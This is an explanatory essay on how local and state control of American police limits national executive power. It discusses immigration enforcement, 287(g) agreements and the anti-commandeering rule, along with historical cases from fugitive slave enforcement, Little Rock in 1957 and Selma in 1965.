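# Local and State Control of Police as a Check on National Executive Power

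## How local control of police can limit a national government

Under local control of police, regional governments, cities or locally elected officials hire, pay and command most of a country's police officers. The national government can pass laws for the whole country, but it employs only a minority of the people who could enforce them. Local authorities who disagree with a national policy can refuse to let their officers, jails and records be used to carry it out. The national executive, meaning the president or central government and the agencies it commands, must then find another way to enforce the policy or accept weaker enforcement. Local officials in the United States have refused to return people who had escaped slavery, and they have also refused to protect Black citizens from segregationist violence, so local control favours no particular cause. It limits national power because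 enforcing a contested law takes many people, though cameras, databases and robots may be changing that.

### Who commands the police

In a unitary state, where regions hold only the powers that the central government grants them, the police usually answer to a national minister. In France, the interior minister directs both the national police and the gendarmerie, a prefect represents the government in each department, and the municipal police who answer to mayors have much narrower powers. A French mayor who objects to a deportation policy can protest but has few officers to withhold. Federations more often leave policing to their member states, as Germany and India do. Both patterns have exceptions. Austria is a federation with a national police force, and England and Wales, though part of a unitary state, have 43 territorial forces whose chief constables decide for themselves whom to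 investigate and arrest.

The United States is near the decentralized end of the range. Gardner and Scott (2022), in *Census of State and Local Law Enforcement Agencies, 2018*, counted 17,541 state and local agencies for the Justice Department's statistical office, which scholars usually round to 18,000. The latest official count of federal officers is in *Federal Law Enforcement Officers, 2023* (Lopez-Jauffret and Goodison, 2026).

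| Employer | Agencies | Full-time officers | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local police departments | 11,824 | 465,891 | 2018 |
| Sheriffs' offices | 3,051 | 192,380 | 2018 |
| State police and highway patrols | 49 | 60,451 | 2018 |
| All state and local agencies, including tribal and special-purpose forces | 17,541 | 787,565 | 2018 |
| Customs and Border Protection | 1 | 46,047 | 2023 |
| Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) | 1 | 14,146 | 2023 |
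| Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) | 1 | 12,318 | 2023 |
| All federal agencies that reported | 88 | 133,798 | 2023 |

The counts come from different years, but there are about six state or local officers for every federal one. The federal share of police on the street is even smaller, since only 9 percent of federal officers mainly do patrol or police response, and 12 percent work in corrections. The federal count excludes the armed forces and the air marshals. With small exceptions, no federal official commands the 788,000 state and local officers. Mayors or councils choose most police chiefs, and governors oversee the state police. Voters elect nearly all sheriffs, the county officers who in most states also run the local jail, and a president cannot dismiss them.

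### What a national government needs from local police

Immigration enforcement shows the dependence well, because the law is wholly federal and the people it concerns live in towns that local officers patrol.

Federal agencies depend on local police partly because they have too few officers of their own. ICE, the agency that arrests and deports people inside the country, had one officer for roughly every 27,000 residents in 2023, while state and local police had one for every 415 residents in 2018. Federal agencies have tried to make up for this shortage since President Nixon's war on drugs, according to *Federalism as a Check on Abuses by Federal Law Enforcement* (2025), a brief from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. They formed joint task forces, which swear in local officers as federal ones and let them work outside their home jurisdiction. If a city recalls those officers,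 the federal agency has to hire replacements or pursue fewer cases.

To arrest someone, federal agents also need to know who the person is, what they look like and where to find them. Local police learn this through ordinary work. They get addresses from emergency calls, number plates from traffic stops and fingerprints from bookings, and patrol officers remember who lives with whom. Without this information, federal agents must buy records, watch buildings for days or stop people based on their appearance. Stopping people based on appearance leads to mistakes. The Brennan Center describes agents in 2025 seizing people who fitted the profile of a Latino immigrant, some of whom turned out to be US citizens. However, information is the hardest form of help to withhold, because records in a shared database stay there after a city council decides to stop sharing, and individual officers have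 passed information to ICE in violation of state laws and local ordinances.

Immigration agents need less staff time to arrest someone who is already in local custody. Local police book people into county jails every day for offences that have nothing to do with immigration. ICE can send the jail a detainer, which asks it to hold a person past release or give notice of the release, so that agents can collect someone who has already been searched and identified. If the jail declines, agents have to find that person at home or at work. In a hypothetical example, two officers who collect ten people from a jail in a day spend 0.2 officer-days on each, while six officers who need a day to arrest two people at large spend three officer-days on each, or fifteen times as much. When jails refuse, an agency with a fixed staff will therefore make fewer arrests or drop the harder ones.

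Public acceptance is harder to measure. Residents open doors, give evidence and stay calm partly because they know the local force and can vote out the people who run it. Federal agents gain some of that acceptance when a local officer accompanies them. They also rely on local police for crowd control. During the Los Angeles protests against immigration raids in June 2025, the city's police chief, Jim McDonnell, told the council that the force had to answer calls for help from its federal partners, although a city law limited help with immigration enforcement. If a local force stayed away, federal agents would have to face the crowd alone or with soldiers, which would hurt the national government politically.

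Federal agents keep their legal powers when local police refuse to help them, but the refusal changes how many arrests they can make, how quickly they can make them, and how visibly they have to work.

### Four ways round a refusal

Money is the gentlest way for a national government to get local police to cooperate. Since 1996 federal law has allowed 287(g) agreements, which authorise local officers to do some federal immigration work. In September 2025 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, began offering to reimburse participating officers' salaries and pay incentives linked to arrests, according to Putman's *DHS introduces program to reimburse 287(g) partner agencies for officer salaries* (2025). The response was large. *Force Multiplied* (Silveira and Rose, 2026) estimates that by October 2026 ICE had deputised about 29,000 state and local officers (the range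 is 26,000 to 33,000), compared with 11,600 deportation officers of its own. Silveira and Rose work for FWD.us, a group that campaigns against the programme, but News From The States' *Federal funds for local police enforcement accelerated Trump immigration crackdown* (2026) also credits the agreements with helping to push arrests that summer to their highest level since President Trump returned to office.

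A newly announced stipend of $60,000 a year for each deputised officer would cost about $1.7 billion a year for a force of that size. Four in five of the agencies that let officers make immigration arrests on patrol serve places with fewer than 50,000 people. These smaller agencies deputise around half their officers, while agencies in larger cities and counties deputise under a tenth. The payments seem to recruit mostly agencies that are willing or short of money. They can still undercut a city that refuses, because the county sheriff or state police may sign up anyway. One American in three lives in a state whose own police or highway patrol has signed up.

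In a takeover, the national government puts an existing police force under its own command. It gains the force's officers, files and cells with a single order, provided the officers obey. The German government did this in Prussia in 1932. President Trump took over the police of Washington, DC, in 2025, which he could do because the capital is not a state. The federal government has no comparable power over a state's police.

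Substitution means doing the work with national personnel or machines, and its drawbacks are now fairly well documented. DHS announced that ICE had grown from 10,000 officers and agents to more than 22,000 within a year (Government Executive, *ICE more than doubled its workforce in 2025*, 2026). The government's own personnel data showed a smaller increase, with 7,114 hires and 1,746 departures across all ICE jobs since the inauguration (NOTUS, *New Federal Workforce Database Contradicts Noem’s Claim of 12,000 New ICE Agents*). The official census had counted 12,318 ICE officers in 2023, more than the 10,000 DHS used as its starting point. In December 2026 the department's internal watchdog concluded that the department had hired and trained deportation officers too quickly (AP, *Trump's ICE hiring surge came with cuts to officer training, watchdog finds*, 2026).

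The quicker way to replace local help is to reassign staff from other federal work. Defense One (2025) reported that by September 2025 Homeland Security Investigations, ICE's criminal-investigation arm, had sent nearly all of its more than 10,000 employees to help with immigration enforcement, alongside about 1,700 staff from the tax agency and nearly 300 diplomatic security staff. Some of the investigators had been working on child exploitation, trafficking and national security cases. Local refusal was only one reason for the reassignments, since the administration also wanted far more arrests than before, but each arrest that agents had to make because a jail would not hand someone over took more federal staff time.

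A national government can also bypass the local police and get the data directly from shared databases, other agencies or private companies. Rahman and Gooding, in *ICE Eyes Major Nationwide Expansion With Up to 1,500 Analysts*, found procurement records from late 2026 showing that ICE was considering hiring contractor analysts at nearly 30 locations. Their specialisms would include biometric identification and agentic AI, which is software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The contract is for criminal investigations, so it does not prove that a deportation project exists. But a retired ICE official told them that agents would spend their time on the street instead of sorting files, which would be an advantage in any kind of enforcement. Data of this kind replaces the patrol officer's knowledge, though someone must still make the arrest.

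### The anti-commandeering rule

A fifth way would be to order local police to help, but in the United States the Supreme Court reads the Constitution to forbid this. Under the anti-commandeering rule, the federal government may not order states or their officers to enact or administer federal policy. An early version of the idea appears in *Prigg v. Pennsylvania* (1842), a fugitive slave case, but the modern rule comes from a dispute over radioactive waste.

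By the 1980s three states were taking the whole country's low-level radioactive waste and wanted to stop. In 1985 Congress passed a law pressing the other states to arrange their own disposal. States that met deadlines would receive money from a surcharge on waste, while states that missed them would pay more to use other states' sites and eventually lose access. Any state that still had no means of disposal by 1996 would have to take ownership of the waste if its producer asked, and pay for any resulting damage. In *New York v. United States* (1992) the Supreme Court upheld the payments and the loss of access but struck down the forced ownership. The Court reasoned that Congress could not order a state either to take the waste or to regulate it as Congress wished, so it could not make a state choose between the two.

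Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's opinion, reprinted in Pepperdine School of Public Policy's *Constitutional Law Cases*, gives a historical reason and a democratic one. Under the Articles of Confederation, the first American constitution, Congress governed largely through the states, and the arrangement worked badly. The delegates of 1787 considered keeping the states as intermediaries but chose a government that acts on individuals. The democratic reason is that voters know whom to punish when Congress openly displaces a state's policy, but if Congress makes the state do the work, voters may blame state officials for a policy that was made in Washington. For example, a voter whose city police start making immigration arrests will be angry with the police chief. O'Connor added that state officials cannot waive the protection because it exists for the benefit of individuals, so New York's earlier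 support for the 1985 law made no difference.

Five years later, *Printz v. United States* applied the rule to state and local executive officers, including sheriffs. *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018) then extended it to prohibitions, in a case about a federal statute that barred states from authorising sports betting. The Supreme Court rejected the argument by the statute's defenders that telling a state to leave its law alone is different from telling it to pass one. It also rejected the argument that the statute was ordinary preemption, the rule that valid federal law displaces conflicting state law. According to Justia's summary of *Murphy*, a valid preemption provision must regulate private actors, and this one gave an order to state legislatures.

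Congress can still influence state policy under this rule. It may attach conditions to federal grants if they have some relation to the purpose of the money, although the Court held in 2012 that Congress may not threaten a financial loss so severe that a state has no real choice but to comply. It may also let states choose between regulating private activity to federal standards and having federal regulation displace their own. *New York* did not address laws that apply to both states and private parties. State judges must still apply federal law.

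For police, the important distinction is between non-cooperation and obstruction. A jail that releases a prisoner on time without telephoning ICE is withholding its own staff and building, and the anti-commandeering rule protects that choice. A deputy who locks the door against federal agents carrying a valid warrant, or hides the person they have come for, is obstructing them and can go to prison. Preemption is a separate issue. If a state fined private landlords for answering federal agents' questions, the dispute would be about whether federal law displaces the fine, and the anti-commandeering rule would give the state little help. The executive branch has an interest in blurring these distinctions. In early 2025 the Justice Department sent prosecutors a memo directing them to investigate state and local officials who failed to comply with its immigration initiatives. *Sharing the Facts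 About State and Local Authority to Set Public Safety*, a guide for such officials from the advocacy group States United, criticises the memo. Much of the sanctuary litigation that followed the memo is about where to draw the line between refusal and interference.

### Madison, the servant's power and the force of custom

James Madison expected states to resist in this way when he argued for ratifying the Constitution in 1788. In Federalist No. 46, he listed the means by which a state could oppose an unpopular federal measure, including its people's "refusal to co-operate with the officers of the Union". He thought one state could create difficulties, a large state serious impediments, and several neighbouring states acting together an obstacle that the federal government would hardly be willing to face. He also expected the federal government to employ far fewer people than the states, which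 is still true of police. Madison admitted that the same means would work against a federal measure that was justified.

Madison pictured states as rivals outside the federal government, whereas Jessica Bulman-Pozen and Heather Gerken, in *Uncooperative Federalism* (2009), looked at the power states have inside it. Because the federal government depends on states to administer many of its programmes, it has to tolerate some defiance. A state that runs a programme can interpret it narrowly, delay carrying it out, or show by its own example that another policy works. On this view, integration gives states leverage, and a state that withdraws entirely loses some of it.

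The Brennan Center argues that federal agencies on joint task forces need local police far more than local police need them, so cities can set terms for their officers and leave if those terms are refused. Its best example is Atlanta, where an officer on an FBI fugitive task force shot an unarmed man in 2019. The officer wore no body camera because federal policy did not allow task force officers to wear them. The city asked for an exception, the federal government refused, and Atlanta withdrew its roughly 25 officers from all federal task forces. Several Minnesota agencies left a similar task force over the same policy, and within a year the Justice Department had changed it. Portland, Oregon, had less success with the FBI's terrorism task force. It withdrew its officers in 2005, sent them back ten years later on a promise of more openness and respect for Oregon's stricter limits on intelligence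 gathering, and voted to leave again in 2018 when the openness did not come. It is much harder for a city council to check whether a secretive task force is keeping its promises than whether officers are wearing body cameras, which any bystander can see. This is particularly true when the city's own officers, once deputised, can sidestep state and local rules.

Trevor Gardner (2019), in *Immigrant Sanctuary as the "Old Normal"*, emphasizes custom more than law or leverage. Gardner uses "police federalism" to mean the relationship between the federal government and state and local governments over the police. He argues that for nearly all of American history the public would not accept local officers as agents of the federal government. This "orthodoxy of police autonomy" survived Prohibition and the federal campaigns against crime. The federal government had never before asked every police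 department to enforce immigration law, so the cities that now refuse are following the older practice. The Court's modern rule dates only from the 1990s, so it cannot explain two centuries of federal restraint.

If Gardner is right, local control is a less secure check than the case law suggests. In Gardner's chronology, the police became partners of the federal government from 1968 and its proxies from 2008. The anti-commandeering rule did not prevent the second change because it only bars the federal government from ordering local police to help. They can still agree to help by contract, so a sheriff who signs a 287(g) agreement breaks with custom but not the law.

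### The objection from the national majority

When local police can refuse to help enforce a law that Congress passed for the whole country, a person's chance of facing enforcement depends on the county where police stop them. Trey Gowdy, a Republican congressman, made this complaint to the Homeland Security secretary in 2015, asking, "How in the hell can a city tell you no?" Refusal may also harm people in other counties, because someone released in one county can commit a crime in the next, where voters had no say in the decision.

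Lawyers add that the rule behind the refusals has weak foundations. *The Political Stakes of Commandeering in Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), a post on the legal blog Dorf on Law, points out that Justice Antonin Scalia conceded in *Printz* that no constitutional text addresses the question. The post also sets out a view that the rule is easiest to defend where it matters least, when it stops Congress from making states pass laws. On this view, Congress almost never has a good reason to make a state pass a law that Congress could pass itself, but it often has good reasons to leave enforcement to local officials. One of them is respect for the states, since the alternative is a bigger federal force.

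In *The Federal Government's Role in Local Policing*, Friedman, Harmon and Heydari object to local control on another ground, the harm that local police themselves do through excessive force, racial discrimination and unregulated surveillance. They see the division of American policing into eighteen thousand separate commands as a large part of the problem. More than 85 percent of local departments have fewer than fifty officers, many lack the expertise to reform, and some don't want to. Friedman and colleagues want Congress to set minimum standards that states could exceed. They think it has the constitutional power to do so, chiefly through its authority to enforce the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantees of equal protection and due process.

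The usual answer is that local refusal to help enforce a federal law does not repeal it. The law applies in San Francisco as it does in rural Texas, and federal officers may enforce it in both, but the national majority loses the free use of local staff. The disagreement is then over whether voting for a law also entitles a majority to the local officers needed to carry it out, or whether it should have to vote the money as well. Requiring the money is a reasonable test of how much the majority wants the policy, and on immigration Congress has largely met it. Silveira and Rose put the sum allocated to DHS, in budget bills passed on party lines, at $261 billion. A majority with that much to spend has less reason to complain that enforcement varies from place to place, and local refusal has less power to limit what it does.

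The federal government can send its own agents to make arrests in a hostile city, but this is much less effective when the national law protects people from their neighbours or from the local police. It cannot send enough agents to answer every call from a family whose sheriff refuses to come.

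## State refusal over slavery and segregation in the United States

Groups of American states have twice refused for decades to help the federal government enforce rights that the Supreme Court had found in the Constitution. Before the Civil War, northern states would not help slaveholders recover people who had escaped from them. After 1954, southern states would not admit Black children to white schools, and southern sheriffs kept Black adults off the voting rolls. Both groups relied on their control of constables, jails and militia, and presidents eventually sent soldiers in both disputes.

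### Escaped people and the local magistrate

The Constitution required the return of anyone "held to service or labor" in one state who escaped into another, but it did not make any official responsible for returning them. *After 1850* (Pinsker 2018) recounts that South Carolina's delegates wanted states to hand over escaped slaves as they handed over criminals, which would have given the job to northern governors. Northern delegates objected to the public expense, and Roger Sherman of Connecticut said he saw no more reason for the public to seize a slave than a horse. The delegates settled on a clause that left it to the claimant to act first.

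Six years later, Congress set out the procedure in *An Act respecting fugitives from justice* (1793), which allowed a slaveholder or an agent to seize a person in another state and take them before a federal judge or any county, city or town magistrate. If the claimant satisfied that official, by oral testimony or an affidavit from the claimant's home state, that the person owed the claimant labour, the official had to issue a certificate allowing the claimant to take the person away. Anyone who obstructed the seizure or knowingly hid the person owed the claimant $500. Congress provided no jury and paid nobody to make arrests. Most states had only one or two federal judges, so a slaveholder in rural Pennsylvania or Ohio usually needed the local justice of the peace.

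Northern states could therefore withhold their help. At first they mostly passed laws against kidnapping, since a slave catcher could easily carry off a free person. Pennsylvania's act of 1826 made it a felony, punishable by at least seven years' hard labour, to take a Black person out of the state by force to enslave them.

The 1826 act led to *Prigg v. Pennsylvania*. Margaret Morgan had left Maryland for Pennsylvania in 1832. In 1837 Edward Prigg, acting for the woman who claimed to own her, obtained a warrant from a justice of the peace in York County, and a constable brought Morgan in. The justice of the peace then refused to take the case, according to the Supreme Court's official report. Prigg took Morgan and her children to Maryland anyway, one of whom was born in Pennsylvania more than a year after her escape. A Pennsylvania court convicted him, and the two states agreed to put the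 question to the Supreme Court.

Justice Joseph Story's opinion for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Prigg v. Pennsylvania* (1842) gave slaveholders most of what they wanted. An owner could recapture a person who had escaped slavery in any state without going to court, provided he did not breach the peace. Only Congress could legislate on the return of fugitives, and Pennsylvania could not punish a seizure that the Constitution protected. But Story also reasoned that if the duty of return was national, the states "cannot, therefore, be compelled" to perform it. Local magistrates could act under the 1793 law if they chose, "unless prohibited by state legislation". Northern legislatures could now order their magistrates to refuse these cases, as the magistrate in York County had done.

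Story may have expected this. Milestone Documents' *Prigg v. Pennsylvania* points out that if the northern states refused, the national government would have to build an enforcement system of its own, and Story had wanted a stronger national government all his life. Chief Justice Roger Taney, who wrote separately, warned that a slaveholder who had to search a large state for a federal judge would have almost no remedy.

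### Closed jails and the Act of 1850

In 1843 Massachusetts became the first state to withdraw its help in recapturing fugitive slaves, after a Boston constable arrested George Latimer for a Virginia claimant and held him in the city jail. The new law barred state judges from hearing claims to fugitives, barred state officers from arresting them and closed the state's jails to them. Other northern states copied it. These "personal liberty laws" were non-cooperation in the strict sense, because they applied only to the state's own employees. Pinsker judges that the Fugitive Slave Act of 1793 became impossible to enforce without the help of northern officials.

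Congress answered with the *Fugitive Slave Act 1850*, which he calls probably the largest expansion of federal criminal law enforcement up to that time. The act gave the hearings to federal commissioners, minor court officers whose number the courts could increase as they saw fit. Commissioners could appoint anyone suitable to make arrests and summon bystanders to help, since "all good citizens are hereby commanded to aid and assist". The accused could not testify, and no state court could interfere with a certificate a commissioner had issued. A commissioner earned ten dollars for sending a person back and five for letting them go. Supporters said the higher fee covered extra paperwork, and opponents called it a bribe. Anyone who hid or rescued a fugitive risked a $1,000 fine, six months in prison and a further $1,000 in damages.

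Congress also guarded against reluctance among federal officers. A marshal who refused a warrant faced a $1,000 fine, and if a prisoner escaped from him, he owed the claimant the full value of that person's labour, whether or not he had allowed the escape. If a claimant swore that he feared a rescue, the officer had to hire as many men as he needed and deliver the prisoner himself, at the Treasury's expense. The Act gave no orders to state officials. It used federal officers in place of local ones and conscripted private citizens to help them, so the modern anti-commandeering rule would not have prevented it.

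Massachusetts had barred its officers since 1843 from helping to capture fugitive slaves, which made it harder for federal officers to hold them in Boston. In February 1851 a deputy marshal arrested Shadrach Minkins, a coffee-house waiter. The jails were closed to such prisoners, so the deputy held him in the courthouse, where a crowd forced the door and sent him to Canada. Two months later the city police helped the marshal despite the state law. According to *Federal Aid in Domestic Disturbances*, a Senate document of 1903, they arrested Thomas Sims on a false charge of theft, ringed the courthouse with chains, and marched him to a ship at five one morning under a guard of 300 armed policemen. The 1843 law had little effect in this case because the men who ran the city and commanded its police wanted the federal law enforced.

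Anthony Burns was the next person returned to slavery from Boston. In May 1854 a crowd attacked the courthouse where the marshal was holding him, and one of the marshal's guards died. The marshal sent for artillerymen with two field guns, then for marines and sailors, and the governor called out the militia. These forces took Burns to the harbour past a crowd that the Senate document puts at 200,000, which is more people than lived in the city. Long Road to Justice's *Anthony Burns and the Fugitive Slave Act* gives a total of 2,000 soldiers and marines and a cost of $40,000. The Liberator's *Cost of Burns' Rendition* gives a Washington newspaper's lower figure of just under $27,000 for the extra police and soldiers alone. Burns wrote from a jail in the South that his owner would take $800 for him, so even on the lower figure the government spent more than thirty times his price to send him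 back. A Black church in Boston raised the money to free him soon afterwards.

Even this operation had relied on the state militia to help control the streets. In 1855 Massachusetts barred its militia from such duty, gave accused fugitives a lawyer and a jury in state court, and threatened state officeholders with dismissal if they also served as commissioners. Edward Loring, who had sent Burns back, lost his post as a state probate judge in 1858. Pinsker finds no official return of a fugitive from New England between the Burns case and the Civil War.

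Pressure from neighbours worked as well as statutes did. Richard McAllister, the commissioner in Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, accounted for nearly 40 percent of all official returns of fugitive slaves while in office. He had to give up his place on his church's vestry. His chief deputies acted as federal agents when they caught people for him, but they depended on local voters for their jobs as constables, and they lost their elections. Federal auditors also queried his expenses, which included more than $233 for a single trip to Maryland. He resigned in 1853.

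### How many people were returned

Most counts go back to Stanley Campbell's *The Slave Catchers* (1970), whose appendix lists 332 people. Later writers often cite 332 as the number of cases under the Act, but Pinsker shows that it includes people whom slaveholders seized without a hearing, and that Campbell found only about 125 federal hearings. Cooper Wingert's review of the scholarship gives the breakdown for people who came before a commissioner or federal judge.

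| The United States, 1850 to 1861 | People | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| On Campbell's list, with or without a hearing | 332 | Pinsker |
| Before a commissioner or federal judge | 191 | Wingert |
| Sent back after such a hearing | 157 | Wingert |
| Escapes in the New York, Boston and Philadelphia records | about 1,250 | Pinsker |
| Escapes in the whole decade, by common estimate | 10,000 or more | Wingert |

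Campbell stressed that commissioners sent back 82 percent of the people who came before them, and he concluded that federal officers had enforced the law faithfully. He dismissed the personal liberty laws as propaganda that had not prevented a single return where the claim was legitimate. Pinsker looks instead at escapes, and estimates that a person who crossed the Mason-Dixon line or the Ohio River was at least ten times more likely to stay free than to return to slavery.

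Both can be right, because a slaveholder who expected riots, lawyers and months of delay often did not make the journey, so his claim never entered Campbell's figures. The geography of the returns fits this explanation. Commissioners sent back 64 people between 1855 and 1861, and nearly three-quarters of these returns were from Ohio to Kentucky, where the claimant only had to cross a river. State law's share of the deterrence is harder to determine. Black-led vigilance committees hid people, warned them and found them lawyers, and would have done so without any statute. The closed jails helped them, since a crowd could break into a courthouse more easily than a prison. Refusal by northern states probably prevented many attempts at recapture, but it gave little protection to someone a determined claimant had already caught.

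### *Ableman v. Booth* and the limits of refusal

Some northern officials obstructed federal enforcement as well as withholding help. In March 1854 federal officers seized Joshua Glover at Racine, Wisconsin, and jailed him in Milwaukee. A hundred armed men from Racine joined several hundred in Milwaukee, and together they broke into the jail and sent Glover to Canada. A federal marshal, Stephen Ableman, arrested the abolitionist editor Sherman Booth for his part in the rescue. The Wisconsin Supreme Court declared the 1850 Act unconstitutional and freed Booth by habeas corpus, the writ that requires a jailer to justify holding a prisoner. A federal jury then convicted Booth, and the state court freed him again.

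In *Ableman v. Booth* (1859) the US Supreme Court unanimously reversed the Wisconsin court. Taney accepted that a state judge could ask a marshal under what authority he held a prisoner. Once the marshal answered that it was federal, the judge had to stop, and the marshal had a duty to resist anyone who tried to take the prisoner. Otherwise, Taney wrote, the national government could not "have lasted a single year". Wisconsin was free under *Prigg* to close its jails and forbid its constables to help Ableman, but it could not release his prisoner.

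*Kentucky v. Dennison* (1861) arose when Ohio's governor refused to hand over a free Black man whom Kentucky had charged with helping an enslaved woman escape. The 1793 Act required governors to surrender people accused of crimes. Chief Justice Taney agreed that the governor had a duty to do so, but he held for the Supreme Court that the federal government had no power to force a governor to comply.

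Obstruction was illegal, but it often succeeded. In 1857 federal marshals in Ohio arrested several people for helping Addison White, who had escaped from Kentucky. The marshals beat an antislavery sheriff who tried to arrest them, and Ohio officers then detained some of the marshals. The governor, Salmon Chase, met President James Buchanan in secret to end the standoff. Both sides dropped all charges, and White's neighbours agreed to buy his freedom. Punishing obstruction was hard because federal juries came from the same towns as the accused. After three famous rescues in 1851, including that of Minkins, prosecutors charged about 75 people, 38 of them with treason, and secured one conviction. In 1854 an Indiana jury convicted a man and sentenced him to one hour's imprisonment, which he served in the courtroom.

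Southern politicians followed these refusals closely, and Georgia's declaration of secession called the fugitive slave law "a dead letter". Slaveholders defended states' rights on almost every other subject, but they had spent a decade demanding more federal force to carry out this law. Wisconsin's judges had used states' rights arguments to free an abolitionist.

### Little Rock, 1957

A century later Arkansas used its own soldiers to block a federal right. The Supreme Court had ruled school segregation unconstitutional in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), and a federal judge had ordered Little Rock to admit Black pupils, eventually nine, to Central High School. Governor Orval Faubus said he had heard that riots were imminent. On 3 September 1957, 270 men of the Arkansas National Guard, the state's part-time military force, surrounded the school, and that evening he ordered them to keep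 Black pupils out. The next morning they turned away Elizabeth Eckford, aged fifteen, who had walked alone through a jeering crowd of about 300. Paul Scheips, in his history for the US Army's Center of Military History, reports that the FBI found no real evidence of threatened violence. A senior Justice Department official called the governor's action "a hoax perpetrated for political reasons".

On 20 September the judge, Ronald Davies, ordered Faubus to stop obstructing the court, and Faubus withdrew the Guard altogether. This left the city police to face a crowd that grew to about 1,000 the following Monday. The police slipped the nine pupils into the school while part of the crowd was attacking Black reporters, but by noon the crowd was so threatening that officials sent the pupils home. One policeman handed in his badge rather than hold back the crowd.

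President Eisenhower had been reluctant to intervene, but the next day he took the whole Arkansas Guard, about 10,000 men, into federal service and sent the 101st Airborne Division. The Guard was the only state force he could take over, and he did so partly to remove it from the governor's control. He did not rely on it to open the school, because an Army survey had given him reason to doubt the guardsmen. According to the survey, about 80 percent would answer a federal call unrelated to the court's order, 75 percent would come if they had to enforce the order, and 65 percent if they had to oppose other state forces such as the police. Roughly 1,000 paratroopers arrived within ten hours of the first alert.

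The city's police chief, Marvin Potts, promised to keep order but refused to escort the pupils or help guard the school. On 25 September, twenty-two paratroopers took the nine pupils in through the front door. The Army kept nearly all of its 114 Black soldiers at a camp outside the city, away from the public. By Friday the commander had reduced the guard on the school to 270 men, the same number Faubus had used to close it.

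The paratroopers left in November, and federalized guardsmen stayed until the end of the school year. The school board then asked to delay desegregation for two and a half years because of the turmoil. The Supreme Court refused in *Cooper v. Aaron* (1958), and all nine justices signed the opinion to show that they were united. They held that the Court's interpretation of the Constitution in *Brown* bound every governor and legislator, and that Arkansas could not set aside the children's rights because of disorder that its own officials had helped to cause.

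Faubus responded by closing all four of the city's public high schools for a year. Justice Department lawyers had listed closure among his options in September 1957, but soldiers could not force the state to keep its schools open. The schools reopened in August 1959, after a federal court struck down the law that had let him close them.

Desegregating one institution could occupy many troops for a long time. When James Meredith became the first Black student at the University of Mississippi in 1962, two people were killed in a riot. The National Guard's *Federalization of Guard up to 2025* dates the federal call-up of the Guard there from 30 September 1962 to 23 October 1963. The federal government could not have done the same for every school district in the South.

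### Selma, 1965

In Dallas County, Alabama, the elected sheriff, Jim Clark, commanded his deputies and a volunteer posse, part of it on horseback. He also controlled the courthouse in Selma where people had to register to vote. More than half of the county's residents were Black, but only about 2 percent of its Black adults were registered when Martin Luther King's organisation joined the local registration campaign in January 1965. Clark's men arrested people queuing to register. In February they used clubs and cattle prods to force a column of teenage demonstrators to run out of town. Wilson Baker, who headed the city police, favoured restraint but had no authority over the sheriff.

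On 7 March about 600 people set out to march to Montgomery, the state capital. Governor George Wallace had forbidden the march. At the Edmund Pettus Bridge, state troopers attacked the marchers with clubs and tear gas, and Clark's posse joined in. Television audiences across the country saw the film that night.

A federal judge ordered Alabama to let a second march through and protect it. When Wallace said the state could not afford the protection, President Johnson took about 1,900 Alabama guardsmen into federal service and added some 2,000 regular soldiers. The marchers reached Montgomery on 25 March. That night members of the Ku Klux Klan shot and killed Viola Liuzzo, a volunteer from Detroit who was driving back from Selma after the march.

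### Local tyranny in a national democracy

In Selma, the sheriff and others prevented almost half of eligible voters from registering. Those residents therefore lacked the power to vote out a bad sheriff, which defenders of local police often argue residents have. Local control of police in Selma protected the local government from its own residents as well as from Washington.

The political scientist Edward Gibson calls this arrangement subnational authoritarianism, meaning undemocratic rule in a state or province of a nationally democratic country. In *Boundary Control* (2012), he compares the American South with provinces in Argentina and Mexico. He argues that local rulers survive by keeping conflicts local, where they control the police, the courts and the election machinery. They also seek influence in the capital so that national leaders leave them alone, as southern Democrats did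 for decades through seniority and the filibuster in Congress. Their opponents usually win only when they bring in national allies. King's organisation chose Selma partly because it expected Clark to be violent in front of cameras. On Gibson's account, a constitution that makes it hard for the national government to intervene helps rulers like Wallace.

In *Paths Out of Dixie* (2015), Robert Mickey treats the eleven former Confederate states as authoritarian enclaves from the 1890s, when they stripped nearly all Black citizens and many poor white ones of the vote, until the early 1970s. His comparison of Mississippi, Georgia and South Carolina includes a case in which more central control of police within a state reduced violence. South Carolina's leaders had stronger control of law enforcement throughout their state, and they used it to admit a Black student to Clemson College peacefully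 in 1963, a few months after the riot in Mississippi. They were segregationists too, but they wanted to avoid federal troops and lost business, and they could make sheriffs and mobs obey.

This is the most serious objection to treating local control as a safeguard, and the fugitive slave cases do not remove it. If the federal government had commanded all of the country's police in 1854, slaveholders would have recovered many more people. With the same power in 1957, it could have gotten nine children in Little Rock to school without paratroopers, if the president had been willing to give the order. Eisenhower's hesitation suggests that presidents would often have been unwilling.

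### Withholding police and using them

The usual reply is that Massachusetts only withheld its constables and jails from people who wanted to seize someone, whereas Arkansas put armed men in front of a school to stop children from exercising a right. In Alabama, Clark likewise used his posse to beat people who wanted to vote. *Prigg* protected the first kind of conduct and *Ableman* and *Cooper* ruled out the second, so a state can keep its power to refuse without gaining any power to coerce.

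The distinction between obstructing and withholding covers the worst southern conduct but not everything that happened at Little Rock, because withholding police protection can also leave people at the mercy of a mob. When Faubus withdrew the Guard on 20 September, he went from obstructing to withholding protection, and the crowd then did what the Guard had done. Potts, too, only withheld his officers when he refused to escort the pupils. In Birmingham, Alabama, in 1961, the police stayed away by arrangement while the Klan beat the Freedom Riders, who were testing the desegregation of interstate buses.

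The effect of a state's refusal therefore depends on what kind of help it withholds. If a jail turns away a slave catcher, the federal government has to spend more time and money, but if the police ignore a beating, the victim is left without protection. The law only partly recognises this difference. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution's due process clause does not generally oblige a state to protect people from private violence, but added that a state may not selectively deny protection to disfavoured minorities. A victim must then prove that the police stayed away because the victim belonged to such a minority, which is difficult when a sheriff can say that he was short of men.

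The northern cases are also a problem for this reply. The men who broke open the Milwaukee jail and the Ohio officers who detained federal marshals were obstructing federal law, yet few people now think that Glover or White should have been returned to slavery. A rule against obstruction would have prohibited what their rescuers did as well as what Faubus did. Such a rule limits how local officials can use force, whatever their cause. It is no guide to whether the cause is just, but it has the advantage of not depending on a president or a sheriff to judge that correctly.

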